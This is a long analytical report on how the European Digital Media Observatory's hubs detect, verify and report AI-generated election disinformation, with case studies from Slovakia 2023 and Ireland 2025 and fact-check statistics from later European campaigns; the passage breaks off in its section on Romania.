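# How the European Digital Media Observatory's hubs monitor deepfakes in national elections

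## The hubs and how they handle a suspected fake before a vote

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) is an EU-funded network of fact-checkers, academic researchers and media-literacy specialists who work on online disinformation. It started in June 2020, and the European University Institute in Florence coordinates it. Fifteen hubs, each covering one country or a few neighbouring ones, do much of the monitoring. During election campaigns they look for false or manipulated content, check it and publish what they find. Since 2023, when a fake audio recording of the politician Michal Šimečka circulated before the Slovak election, that work has included AI-generated voices, images and video.

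Each hub is a consortium, and the members differ by country. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) lists three members of EDMO Ireland: a media institute at Dublin City University, the fact-checking desk of the news site TheJournal, and the analytics company NewsWhip. The Hungarian hub, HDMO, includes the research institute Political Capital and the fact-checking site Lakmusz. Other hubs cover more than one country. CEDMO covers Czechia, Slovakia and Poland; GADMO covers Germany and Austria; BROD covers Bulgaria and Romania; and MedDMO covers Greece, Cyprus and Malta.

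The EU pays part of the hubs' costs, in EDMO Ireland's case through the Digital Europe Programme. Each hub runs its own project under its own funding terms, and the central organisation coordinates the hubs but does not direct them. According to EDMO's *D.17 Public Report* (2024), the hubs elect three members of EDMO's Executive Board every year.

Hubs can publish their findings and send alerts, but they cannot take down posts, label them or penalise platforms. EDMO says on its public page of election alerts that deciding what to do next is the platforms' "sole responsibility".

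### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and the rest

AI-generated content, the broadest term, covers images, audio or video that generative AI produced wholly or partly, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. *The Enforcement Gap* (Voltsichina, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) describes a photorealistic video advertisement from the 2026 Hungarian campaign about a fictional married couple who own matching mugs. The man is fighting in a war, and a gunshot kills him while he is drinking.

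A deepfake shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. During the 2025 Irish presidential campaign, a deepfake video showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. The Irish Examiner's *Social media firms seldom acted on reports of disinformation* (2026) names her as the target.

A cheapfake is real footage made misleading by cuts, false subtitles or altered sound, which requires no AI. In *Four General Elections, Four Information Battlegrounds*, EDMO's board chair, Cesarini (2026), cites the "Videogate" affair in Cyprus as an example of selective editing and misleading sequencing. But the people who made that material also laid synthetic audio over it, so one researcher could reasonably count it as AI-generated content and another as a cheapfake. This ambiguity matters when comparing totals between hubs.

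### What a hub should do, and when

EDMO wrote down a common procedure in 2026. It set up a taskforce for elections and crises on 15 April, three days after the Hungarian vote. The taskforce's 19 experts approved guidelines on 11 June, by 17 votes with two abstentions, and the Executive Board adopted them unanimously on 22 June (EDMO, 2026). The campaigns in Slovakia, Germany, Ireland and Hungary all came before the guidelines, which are therefore better evidence of how hubs now intend to work than of how they worked then.

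They are also not binding, so a hub that lacks the money or staff may depart from them. EDMO recommends that the hub explain why by email, if possible a month before preparations begin, and describe what it will do instead. A departure must not in itself count against the hub when the EU assesses its grant obligations.

Hubs should start preparing at least two months before the vote. Their members meet, decide who will analyse data and who will check politicians' claims, and draw up a publishing plan. They secure access to data, such as lists of suspicious accounts and viral posts, and to tools that detect AI-generated content, monitor social media and transcribe debates live. They also contact newsrooms that might publish their findings and keep an internal log for later reporting.

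Hubs first publish a general analysis of the country's disinformation problems. They then publish briefs every week, or every two weeks if they cannot manage that, and special analyses of particular subjects. EDMO gives AI-generated disinformation as one example of such a subject. A review of the whole campaign should ideally appear within one or two weeks of the vote. Hubs publish in their own languages, and EDMO carries the material in English.

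The guidelines give little detail on the hardest step, deciding whether a clip is synthetic. They contain no list of approved tools and no standard for how sure a hub must be. EDMO does offer one tool of its own, a synthetic-audio detector that it added in 2024 to Truly Media, the secure online platform where its members analyse suspicious material. The detector checks for both synthetic voices and the playback of voice recordings. The user submits a recording and receives a score between 0 and 1, which EDMO describes as the probability of a positive result.

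That second function calls for care, because a genuine conversation that someone played through a loudspeaker and recorded again might score high although nobody invented a word of it. False alarms could also outnumber correct flags if fakes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one recording in twenty is synthetic, and that a detector catches 90% of the fakes but wrongly flags 10% of the genuine recordings. Out of 1,000 recordings, it would flag 45 fakes and 95 genuine ones, so about two flags in three would be wrong. EDMO's description of the service includes no error rates. The detector also can't help with silent images. In its 2026 guidelines, EDMO mentions "AI-detection tools and pools of experts" together and leaves the choice of both to each hub.

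### The Rapid Response System

A published fact-check may come too late for a clip that spreads in the last days of a campaign. For urgent cases, the hubs can use the Rapid Response System (RRS), a reporting channel under the EU's voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation. Meta, Google, Microsoft and TikTok take part in the system, but X, which left the Code in 2023, does not. According to the Code's *Elections* page, the signatories first tried the system at the 2024 European elections. It now opens automatically four weeks before voting day and closes one week after.

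Put together, the Code's rules and EDMO's guidelines give this sequence:

1. The hub picks one person or team to run the system, ideally with at least three people in support, and sets up an email address in the hub's name.
2. That team meets EDMO, then the European Commission and the platforms, and the hub announces publicly that it is taking part. In Ireland, Meta and TikTok gave the hub access to reporting portals, while YouTube and LinkedIn named individual staff to contact.
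3. When the hub finds a suspect item, it reports it through the platform's ordinary flagging tool first, and then through the RRS.
4. The notification gives the reason for the report in neutral language. It does not ask for removal, a label or any other particular action, and it leaves out the names of the hub's members.
5. The platform reviews the item against its own policies and decides whether to act. It has made no commitment to do so.
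6. The hub shares its notifications in aggregate with the Code's taskforce, which includes Commission staff, and publishes a list of them. After the vote it publishes an analysis of the platforms' responses.

The Commission provides logistical support and cannot flag anything itself. A hub should not require fact-checkers to report an item before they have covered it in a published article. This respects their professional codes, but it may delay reporting when a clip appears two days before a vote.

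Hubs may report falsehoods about ballots and postal voting, as well as false content about migration, the economy or foreign policy. EDMO lists demonstrably false content and unlabelled AI-generated content separately among the things hubs have already reported. A hub can therefore report an AI video because its content is false or because it lacks a label. If the complaint is only about the missing label, the hub has to establish that the video is AI-generated but does not have to disprove its claims.

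Hubs do not report politicians' own statements through the RRS, even when they are demonstrably false. EDMO believes that opponents, journalists and fact-checkers should answer them in public, rather than platforms. The exemption does not cover everything on a politician's account, so if a party leader posts a deceptive AI-generated video without a label, the hub may report it. Exceptional cases go to EDMO's taskforce, presumably including a video in which a politician reads out a false claim over AI-generated pictures.

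### What platforms did with the reports

Hubs and their partners have published figures for three national votes. The German figures come from GADMO's *Facts against Fakes* (2025), a newsletter from the week of the February election.

| Vote | Who reported | What they reported | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, February 2025 | CORRECTIV, a GADMO partner | 201 false claims on TikTok | TikTok saw a violation in 21 | GADMO |
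| Ireland, October 2025 | EDMO Ireland | 177 items on five services | Action on about half | O'Brien and Culloty |
| Hungary, April 2026 | Political Capital | 1,739 items on Meta's services | 73% removed | Voltsichina and colleagues |
| Hungary, April 2026 | Lakmusz | 86 web addresses on Meta's services | 77% removed | Voltsichina and colleagues |
| Hungary, April 2026 | Political Capital | 15 Google advertisements | None removed | Voltsichina and colleagues |
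| Hungary, April 2026 | Political Capital | 105 TikTok accounts | TikTok found no violation | Voltsichina and colleagues |

The low German figure, roughly one in ten, is weak evidence about deepfakes because CORRECTIV was testing how TikTok handles election falsehoods in general, including invented quotes and misleading guides to party manifestos. GADMO does not mention whether the reports went through the RRS, or how many of the 201 items involved AI. By contrast, TikTok removed 394 of the 482 "murky" accounts flagged across the German, Romanian and Polish elections of 2025 by Democracy Reporting International, a signatory of the Code outside the hub network. Platforms may find it easier to act on a dubious account than to rule on a false claim, but that would not explain why TikTok left the 105 Hungarian accounts alone.

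Ireland has the most useful breakdown. Of the 177 items, 26 were AI-generated. YouTube and TikTok acted on half of those, and no other platform acted on any. Platforms acted on 13 of the 85 items of electoral disinformation. They acted on about half of all items, but that includes 49 items of illegal election-day content, such as pictures of spoiled votes, all of which they removed or geographically blocked. Without those 49, the share falls to about three in ten. TikTok took six hours on average to act, while many items on other platforms stayed up for days.

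Meta removed far more in Hungary, taking down 73% of everything that Political Capital reported but only 61% of the advertisements. The lower rate for advertisements is surprising because Meta had stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in October 2025, so a hub could point to a clear ban and nobody had to decide whether a video was synthetic or false. Removal also often achieved little. One Facebook page ran 121 advertisements for five AI-generated videos, and in 96% of cases a new advertisement for the same video appeared on the day the last one ended or the day after. Some of those advertisements had expired rather than been removed, and Meta's public archive does not always show which. When Lakmusz raised AI labelling directly, over three pages with unlabelled AI videos of political figures, Meta deleted two of the pages, left the third alone and labelled nothing, although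 its own policy provides for labels.

The smaller votes of spring 2026 add some evidence about the channel. In Cyprus, direct contact with platforms and the Commission brought much faster responses than the standard reporting tools, according to MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the Rapid Response System*. In Malta, the prime minister called a snap election on 27 April for 30 May, which left five days before the RRS window opened instead of the two months in the timetable. The team joined at short notice after hearing about the process from colleagues in Cyprus, according to MedDMO's *Ex-post analysis of the rapid response system during Malta's 2026 general elections*. In Bulgaria, BROD's *Vulnerabilities in information resilience during election campaigns on social media* (2026) found that content in breach of Facebook's and TikTok's own policies circulated freely until someone reported it individually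 and cited the policy. If that holds elsewhere, removals depend heavily on what a small team happens to notice.

### The censorship charge

Critics see the same channel as a way for the EU to suppress opinion. In February 2026, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee, in *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), accused the Commission of controlling online speech worldwide to suppress narratives that threaten its power. The Commission called the allegations "pure nonsense" (Nuttall, 2026, *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*). In March, Csaba Dömötör, a member of the European Parliament for Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz, criticized the RRS itself. According to XpatLoop's *Facebook Blockade?* (2026), he said that activist groups and "so-called fact-checkers" flag content, which companies must then demote or face massive fines. He wanted to know which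 Hungarian groups were involved.

On 10 April, two days before the Hungarian vote, the committee's chairman Jim Jordan and his fellow Republican Chris Smith wrote to the Commission. In the passages quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *US lawmakers allege European Commission interference, censorship ahead of Hungary election* (2026), they accuse the Commission of pressing platforms to censor content in a politically biased way, and urge it not to do so in Hungary. Those passages do not mention the RRS, but EDMO's *Orbán has been defeated, but what comes next?* (2026) summarises the letter as a claim that the system is a tool for censoring pro-Orbán voices. EDMO replied that civil society organisations only bring content to the platforms' attention, and that platforms always decide under their own rules and bear sole responsibility. Cesarini later called the accusation simply wrong.

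EDMO is right on the formal point, and Dömötör's "must" is not in the rules. The results also support EDMO, because they show that the companies did not treat a flag as an order. Google removed none of the 15 advertisements, TikTok acted on none of the 105 accounts, and platforms in Ireland took no action on most of the reported disinformation.

Indirect pressure is harder to rule out. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to reduce risks to elections, and its staff also receive the hubs' notifications in aggregate. Voltsichina and colleagues, several of whom belong to HDMO, argue that Google's failure to remove or answer anything flagged to it probably breaches the Act, and call for enforcement. A platform's lawyers could reasonably conclude that ignoring flags could bring enforcement, whatever the Code's wording.

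The published Hungarian totals do not show which party the 1,739 items favoured, so they cannot be used to determine whether there was bias against Orbán's side. Even a lopsided total would not prove bias if, as EDMO maintains, pro-Orbán forces produced the vast majority of the disinformation. The lists of notifications that hubs should now publish will help only in part, because a hub may describe a batch of posts without identifying them. Notifications also omit the names of the hub's members to protect them from harassment, which EDMO says can follow reports by foreign states.

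## Reconstructing single fakes: Slovakia 2023 and Ireland 2025

Journalists and researchers have reconstructed individual cases to try to learn how a fake spreads and whether it changes votes, because counts of flagged and removed posts show little about either. One of the best documented cases is the fake recording of Michal Šimečka, which appeared on 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election.

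Šimečka led Progressive Slovakia (PS), a liberal, pro-European party. His main opponent was the former prime minister Robert Fico, whose party, Smer, promised to end military aid to Ukraine. The fake was a video lasting 2 minutes 13 seconds. It showed separate still photographs of Šimečka and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the daily Denník N, while two voices like theirs discussed getting votes from Roma settlements and paying Tódová in a way that nobody could call a bribe. The sound was poor, so the video had subtitles.

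### From Telegram to Facebook

Most of the times given below come from *Fake Voices of Europe*, a case study by the International Press Institute and the German newspaper taz. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) also gives the time when the news agency AFP began its check.

| Time in Bratislava | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata | Unknown |
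| 10:43 | The agency RIA Novosti reports a claim by Russia's foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, that the US is interfering to help PS | Russian state |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwards the video on Telegram | Politician |
| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook | Politician |
| About 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová the link | Member of the public |
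| 15:45 | AFP begins checking | CEDMO fact-checker |
| 15:58 | Denník N posts that the video is a hoax | Newspaper |
| 16:41 | The police warn of manipulative videos and recordings | State |
| 21:51 | AFP publishes its analysis | CEDMO fact-checker |
| 22:47 | Denník N publishes a longer statement, with comment from the Interior Ministry | Newspaper |

The video has been traced only as far as a private Telegram account called "Gabika Ha", from which Harabin forwarded it, and this does not establish who made it. He had forwarded material from the same account 27 times, starting in 2021. When Kőváry Sólymos phoned him, he said he did not remember sharing anything of the kind, and he hung up after she asked whether the account belonged to his wife, Gabriela.

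The order of events matters for the suspicion of Russian involvement. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) puts Naryshkin's statement two hours after Harabin's post and treats it as a reference to the recording. But RIA Novosti carried the statement at 11:43 Moscow time (10:43 in Bratislava), before Harabin's post, so Naryshkin cannot have been reacting to it. He may have known that a video was coming, or the two may have drawn on the same story of a rigged election. Daniel Milo, who headed the Interior Ministry's Centre for Combating Hybrid Threats, saw similarities but said he could not prove a connection.

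Most of the video's known views were on Facebook. Harabin's Telegram post drew about 13,000 views, compared with roughly 50,000 for Marček's posts on two Facebook accounts. Robert Barca, the AFP fact-checker on the case, put the total at more than 100,000 views, plus 30,000 from one Instagram post. Other accounts describe a larger audience. The Dial reports 100,000 people, whereas Barca counted views, and in a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, an expert at the Slovak company Gerulata speaks of hundreds of thousands of listeners. The expert could be right, because nobody could count the chain emails or the closed Telegram groups, but the published counts are lower.

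### Who checked it, and how sure they were

CEDMO as a hub played little part in the response that day. AFP is one of its fact-checking organisations, along with Demagog.sk and Infosecurity.sk, but it was also checking Slovak Facebook content for Meta, and people in what Barca called the expert community had alerted AFP to the posts. The Council for Media Services, the Slovak media regulator, worked with Milo's centre and asked Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok to block the recording or label it as fake. Hubs had no Rapid Response System to use until the following year.

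AFP concluded that the conversation was not authentic. Barca told Kőváry Sólymos that he knew of no affordable and reliable way to detect AI-generated audio, and EDMO did not have its own detector until 2024. He consulted specialists in technology, social platforms and hybrid threats, and in his article he pointed to passages where the intonation and melody of the speech sounded unnatural. Milo's staff also judged the recording by how the two voices spoke. Josef Šlerka, a data analyst at the Czech investigative site investigace.cz, agreed that the video was fake but could not tell whether someone had dubbed an existing recording with AI or had trained a model on the voices and generated the audio from scratch.

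AFP's verdict therefore combines the claim that the conversation never happened with the less well-supported claim that AI produced the voices. The evidence for the first claim includes denials from both supposed speakers. ANSA's *Disinformation alarm in Slovakia fuelled by IA* (2023) quotes Šimečka calling the recording a "colossal, evident piece of nonsense". A guilty politician would have denied it too, but the odd pauses and broken-off sentences also suggest that the conversation never happened. The second claim depends almost entirely on experts listening to the recording. It is very probably correct, but nobody has published a measurement showing how probable it is.

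The Dial reports that TikTok acted first, in the early afternoon, and that Meta had begun blocking posts by late evening. The time given for TikTok is hard to reconcile with IPI's timeline, in which the video reached TikTok at about 4 p.m. On Facebook, AFP's verdict led to a "false" label and a link to AFP's article. Marček's post stayed online with the label. The video also stayed up on Telegram, which had refused to sign the EU's Code.

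Ján Hargaš, who dealt with disinformation attacks for PS, complained that the damage takes a few hours and the reaction takes days. But AFP needed less than seven hours from Marček's post, which is quick for a fact-check. Testing Hargaš's point would require knowing how many of the 130,000 views came before the label, and none of the reconstructions includes that number.

Tódová filed a complaint for defamation and infringement of her rights. In January 2024 the prosecutor refused to open a criminal investigation because, Tódová told IPI, there was no recognisable offence. The prosecutor had reversed that decision by 6 March, according to Women Press Freedom's *Slovakia* (2023, later updated). On 25 November 2024 CEDMO returned to the case with "How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia", an analysis whose full title adds that the police will investigate the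 recording for a third time.

### Election silence

Slovak law forbids campaigning and polling in the 48 hours before a vote, and the video appeared just after that period had begun. Denník N still denied the story within 40 minutes of Tódová receiving the link, Šimečka dismissed it on X, and AFP published a full analysis the same evening. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Hungarian hub HDMO, therefore goes too far when it states, citing CEDMO's analysis, that the timing prevented parties and the media from responding.

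The silence made official replies vaguer. According to The Dial, authorities could say only that the recording concerned the chairman of one of the parties. The police warned of fake videos and recordings in general, so a voter who had received the clip and a transcript in a chain email could read the warning without learning which video it was about. Newsrooms other than Denník N also had a legal reason not to cover the story.

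Meanwhile, people who ignored the rule or were outside its reach kept making public statements. Marček added a comment to his post declaring PS finished and Šimečka a traitor. On Friday evening, the Russian state channel Rossiya 1 broadcast an interview in which Harabin said there were many signs of a rigged election. The foreign press was also free to report, and Bloomberg Law's *Trolls in Slovakian Election Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* (2023) described the fake that same day.

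The rule still has some merit here, because if every television bulletin had debunked the recording on Friday night, many more Slovaks would have heard the accusation.

### What voters already believed

The day before the video appeared, CEDMO published *Disinformation Narratives in Slovakia* (2023), a brief on the campaign that covers 110 Slovak fact-checks from the third quarter of the year, 38 of them on domestic politics. CEDMO's fact-checkers had already checked several stories about rigged voting. One was that the Slovak cybersecurity company ESET was involved in election fraud, an accusation that a court had rejected and that Harabin repeated on Rossiya 1 two days later. In CEDMO's July survey of 1,005 Slovaks, 45% expected a foreign power to influence the election. Of those, 63% suspected the US and only 32% Russia.

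Accounts of the recording often give a higher figure for public concern about election fraud than the hub's own report does. Kőváry Sólymos writes that up to 54% of voters feared election fraud, according to a new CEDMO survey. CEDMO (2023) reports on a slightly different question, whether respondents found a story about possible election rigging credible. In the first wave, from 31 August to 8 September, 51% did, and in the second, from 22 September to 1 October, 53% did. The report does include a figure of 54%, but for the claim that Ukrainians received more financial support than Slovak pensioners. About half of respondents therefore found the fraud story credible before anyone had heard the recording.

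CEDMO's second wave surveyed 2,106 people over ten days, and the video came out on the seventh day, 28 September. A question about the recording, or a comparison of answers from before and after that date, would have provided the only survey evidence on it from the days around the vote. CEDMO's (2023) report on the wave includes neither. More than half of the respondents could not name a specific false story from the past month, and those who could mostly mentioned domestic politics or the war in Ukraine. The rise from 51% to 53% can't substitute for such evidence, since most of the second-wave fieldwork came before the video and a two-point change is within the margin of error for samples of this size.

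CEDMO interviewed another 2,117 people in the second half of October. In its report on that third wave, CEDMO (2023) again gives no result on the recording, but finds that Smer voters came across, believed and shared false stories more often than the general population. Tódová similarly said that her friends and readers knew the recording was a deepfake, while people who had voted for Smer or the far-right party Republika thought it was real. If she was right, most believers were people Šimečka could never have won over, and the recording could have helped Fico mainly by getting more of them to vote.

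### Did it change the result?

Demény and colleagues think the recording's effect was visible in the results. In the last week of the campaign, the pollster Focus had Smer 1.5 percentage points ahead of PS, and Median had it 0.5 points ahead. The recording came out after these polls, and Smer then won by 4.9 points, with 22.9% against 18%. Its lead was 3.4 points larger than in the Focus poll and 4.4 points larger than in the Median poll.

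Even if the recording caused all of that growth, it did not decide who came first, because Smer was already ahead in both polls. It could still have mattered for seats and for the coalition that Fico went on to form. But there are several other ways to get from a small lead in the polls to a larger one in the count:

change in the lead = sampling error + error from who answers polls + late decisions for other reasons + effect of the recording

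The polls and the official count supply only the left-hand side, so nobody can work out the last term without knowing the other three.

In a poll of 1,000 people with two parties near 20%, sampling error alone gives the gap between them a margin of about four points either way, compared with about two and a half points for each party's share. A measured lead of 1.5 points is therefore compatible with a true lead of 4.9. *Opinion Poll by NMS, 5–9 September 2023* (2023), conducted before the file existed, came close to the final result, with Smer on 22.0% and PS on 18.1%.

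Late decisions by voters are also a plausible cause. The Dial reported that about 30% were still undecided a week before the recording began to circulate. Another fake of Šimečka in those days had him planning to raise taxes on beer.

De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, offer the best evidence on who answers polls. They argue that distrustful Fico supporters were unwilling to talk to pollsters, and they point out that the exit polls had Šimečka in the lead. People answer exit polls after they have voted, so anyone who had switched to Smer because of the recording would have counted as a Smer voter. The exit polls still understated Smer, an error that reluctance to answer can explain but the recording can't easily. If the same reluctance affected the previous week's surveys, it accounts for some of the gap that Demény and colleagues attribute to the deepfake. The director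 of Focus, the source of one of their two polls, admitted after the election that the company had made a mistake.

The rest of De Nadal and Jančárik's case concerns longer-term conditions. Pro-Kremlin websites had been active in Slovakia since at least 2010. Nearly four in five Slovaks regarded Russia as a traditional Slavic brother, and only 18% trusted their government before the election. In a separate survey by CEDMO (2023), 15% were satisfied with the way democracy worked, a little over half the Czech and Polish levels. These conditions help explain why so many people wanted Fico, but they explain much less about a change during the final week. They may even have made the recording more effective, as De Nadal and Jančárik accept when they call the distrust fertile ground for it.

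About three million people voted, so the increase of 3.4 to 4.4 points in Smer's lead over PS corresponds to roughly 100,000 to 130,000 votes. Each voter who moves from PS to Smer changes the gap by two votes, so the fake would have had to persuade some 50,000 to 65,000 people to switch to explain the whole increase. AFP counted about 130,000 views on Facebook and Instagram, including repeat views and views by people who already supported Smer. It is hard to believe that at least two in five of those views converted a PS voter. The fake may still have had a smaller effect, through unseen sharing by email and Telegram or by raising turnout among Fico's supporters.

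*The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* argues for that last possibility, that the recording mobilised disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative because it lacks data. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the 2024 elections, finds that people have overestimated generative AI's influence on results. This general pattern from other countries gives some reason to doubt that the recording affected Slovakia's result, but it can't settle what happened there in two days.

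### The fake RTÉ bulletin

A more elaborate fake targeted Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, again just days before the vote. Late on Tuesday 21 October, after a candidates' debate on the public broadcaster RTÉ, a video imitating RTÉ's Nine O'Clock News appeared. According to EDMO Ireland, the newsreader Sharon Ní Bheoláin seemed to announce that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and AI-generated footage showed Connolly confirming it. A fake version of the political correspondent Paul Cunningham then said that the election was off and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would become president by default.

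The hub played a more public role than CEDMO had in 2023. One of its researchers, Aidan O'Brien, discussed the video on RTÉ's real evening news. The hub called the video the most sophisticated AI-generated disinformation of the campaign, and Meta had removed it by Wednesday. The hub's job was easier than AFP's, because a candidate can refute a report of her withdrawal by saying she is still running, and no one needs to analyse the audio. Šimečka and Tódová had to deny a private conversation and could not prove that it had never taken place.

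Demény and colleagues suggest that this video had an effect too. They write that Connolly's support rose through October to a peak of 44% on the 21st and had dropped to 40% by the 23rd, after the video had confused her supporters. They name neither the pollsters nor the dates of the interviews, both of which are essential for comparing the figures. The two figures come from separate news reports, published on 22 and 23 October. If different companies did the polling, a difference in how they treat undecided voters could explain the four-point drop by itself. Even if one company did both polls, with samples of 1,000, a drop of that size would be within the margin of error.

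The interview dates matter just as much, because the video came out late on Tuesday night and only people interviewed from then on could have seen it. If a fifth of the interviews for the later poll took place after that, Connolly's support among those respondents would have had to fall by 20 points to pull the overall figure down by four. The Irish Examiner report that Demény and colleagues cite for the 40% does not suggest a collapse either, as its headline was that Connolly "extends commanding lead over Humphreys".

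Connolly won with 63% of first-preference votes. In the Slovak case, Demény and colleagues compared the last polls with the result and attributed the difference to the deepfake. The same method applied to Ireland would imply that the fake bulletin gained Connolly 23 points, but the difference more likely arose because the poll figures included undecided voters and the official result did not. To measure an effect in either country, researchers would have had to interview the same voters before and after the fake appeared, record who had seen it, and compare those voters with similar ones who had not.

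## Fact-checking whole campaigns: Germany, Romania, Poland, Czechia and later votes

Hubs use their members' fact-checks and regular bulletins to judge how common fakes are in a campaign, which reconstructions of single fakes don't show. GADMO sent out seven weekly newsletters around the German election of February 2025, each with a selection of its partners' fact-checks. In Romania, the civic organisation Funky Citizens, a member of BROD, sorted suspicious links by the story they spread and compared each reporting period with the one before. After the Polish and Czech votes, CEDMO published overviews of the campaigns that combined fact-checks with survey results. EDMO also collects figures for the whole network by sending fact-checkers a questionnaire for its monthly briefs.

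### AI's share of fact-checks

In February 2025, 33 organisations in the network published 1,376 fact-checks, of which 79 (6%) dealt with AI-generated content, according to EDMO's *The Trump Effect on Disinformation* (2025). The share had fallen since January, even though Germany voted in February. By December it had reached a new record of about 16% (252 of 1,605 articles), according to the French edition of EDMO's brief (2026).

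It is tempting to read these percentages as AI's share of what voters see, but they are shares of fact-checks, and of fact-checks on every subject from vaccines to the Pope's health. Fact-checkers don't draw posts at random. They choose items that look doubtful, seem to be spreading and contain something they can test. Suppose that an AI-generated post is *r* times as likely as any other post to end up in a fact-check. If *p* is AI's share of all posts and *f* is its share of fact-checks, then:

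f / (1 − f) = r × p / (1 − p)

If *f* is 6%, AI's true share would be about 0.6% with *r* at 10 and about 11% with *r* at one half. Either could be right, because nobody has measured *r*, which probably differs between countries and changes over time. A deepfake of a party leader is far more likely to attract a fact-checker than an ordinary photograph of a rally, which raises *r*. But an AI-generated picture of smiling families under a party logo makes no claim that anyone could check, and if most AI content is of that kind, *r* could fall below one.

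This also affects the trend. Between February and December, the odds on the left-hand side of the equation roughly tripled. AI-generated posts may have become three times as common relative to other posts, fact-checkers may have become three times as likely to pick them, or both changes may have contributed. A real increase is very likely, given how much cheaper and better the generators became in 2025, but its size is unknown. The group of fact-checkers also changed, since EDMO (2026) lists 38 contributing organisations for December.

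The briefs also count fact-checking articles rather than individual fakes. In February, fact-checkers in Germany, Portugal and Spain each published an article on videos that supposedly showed someone destroying postal votes for the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). The total can therefore include a popular fake several times and an obscure one once or not at all.

### Germany: few AI items, and a Russian operation

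GADMO hardly mentioned AI in its seven newsletters and described none of the false items in them as AI-generated. Several were invented stories, such as the claim that Olaf Scholz and Christian Lindner, rivals of the Christian Democrat Friedrich Merz, had lost villas in the Los Angeles wildfires. GADMO also found people taking satire at face value, including a poster on which the Social Democrats promised to fight pensioner poverty by raising the bottle deposit. On TikTok, it found accounts that passed off old protests against the far right as AfD rallies and had altered the sound to match, which makes the clips cheapfakes.

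The campaign may have included AI content even though none appears in these seven, because a short newsletter may leave out how a picture was made. EDMO's February brief mentions videos of fake influencers, created with AI to sway German voters. The best documented cases come from *Influence operation exposed*, an investigation by CORRECTIV, a GADMO partner. Working with the company NewsGuard and the Gnida Project, CORRECTIV traced more than 100 German-language websites to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation that had targeted the US election a few months earlier. The operators registered at least 99 of the domains after 19 November 2024, once it was clear that Germany would vote early.

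Three politicians stand out among the targets. A false article and video accused Robert Habeck, the Greens' leading candidate, of abusing a young woman. Another false story claimed that the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, met a gigolo on trips to Africa. In a deepfake video, a supposed former colleague accused Marcus Faber, a liberal who chaired the parliamentary defence committee and strongly supported Ukraine, of being a Russian agent. The video came out the day before the governing coalition collapsed, and hardly anyone noticed it.

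CORRECTIV individually identifies only the Faber video as a deepfake, and even that label depends on whether the "colleague" was a real person. If the operators invented him, the clip is AI-generated but does not impersonate anyone. For the other videos, CORRECTIV writes that the operation used actors or deepfake technology. Smirnova, Schwarz and Nazari, in *Storm-1516 and R-FBI*, similarly call the videos "staged or AI-manipulated". A hired actress could have played Habeck's accuser, in which case an AI detector would have been correct to find nothing.

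The evidence for AI-written text is firmer. NewsGuard found that the sites used AI to rewrite articles from right-wing and pro-Russian outlets, so each site had ordinary-looking news around the occasional planted story. One planted story claimed that Germany had agreed to bring in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. It cited articles in two established African news outlets, but both were paid content. One of the outlets, *The South African*, told CORRECTIV that it had received 12,000 rand (about €620) for its article, which probably added more to the story's credibility than any software did.

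Smirnova and colleagues found four TikTok videos, all from one account, that carried claims from Storm-1516 and from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation that the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. The videos had a combined 3.9 million views, while the account's usual posts, screen recordings of the Russian state broadcaster RT, drew few. The researchers therefore suspect that someone boosted the four videos artificially. If so, 3.9 million overstates the number of Germans who watched them.

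Shortly before the vote, another video showed postal ballots from Leipzig with the AfD missing. GADMO called it a forgery and suspected Storm-1516, because the accounts sharing it had spread the operation's earlier fakes. Reuters (2025) reported that the interior ministry also saw signs of a link. Neither attribution depends on AI, and GADMO did not say that AI had produced the video. A Russian operation could make such a video without synthetic media by filming forged ballot papers.

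### Two counts of party posts

Two research teams avoided the selection problem by starting from a defined set of posts and counting the AI-generated ones. According to Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025), about 7% of the posts on AfD party accounts on Facebook and Instagram contained AI-generated content, a higher share than for any other party. For *A new face of political advertising?* (2025), Geise, Luther and colleagues examined Instagram posts by the major parties and their youth organisations over the six weeks before the vote, and also found that the AfD used synthetic images significantly more than its competitors. Most of the synthetic images were photorealistic, and many had no clear label.

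In the second study, Geise and colleagues counted only images generated entirely by AI, with no photographic source, and left out manipulated pictures of real events. They would have counted an invented street scene but not an altered photograph of Merz. They had to recognise the images from visible clues, so they may have missed the most convincing ones.

These counts can be expressed as shares, but only of what official accounts posted. The AfD published its AI images under its own name, as advertising, while Storm-1516 worked through fake news sites and friendly influencers who appear in neither sample. So the 7% and EDMO's 6% for the same month are similar but do not confirm each other. The 7% is a share of one party's posts, while the 6% is a share of articles by fact-checkers in many countries, who would have had little reason to check most of those posts.

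### Romania: fake popularity and fake videos

In Romania the main problem was manufactured popularity. The far-right outsider Călin Georgescu came first in the opening round of the presidential election in November 2024, and the Constitutional Court then annulled the vote. The dispute centred on coordinated promotion on TikTok, where networks of accounts can push a candidate's videos until the platform's algorithm recommends them to other users. The videos can be genuine, so a fact-checker who examines them one at a time will find nothing synthetic.

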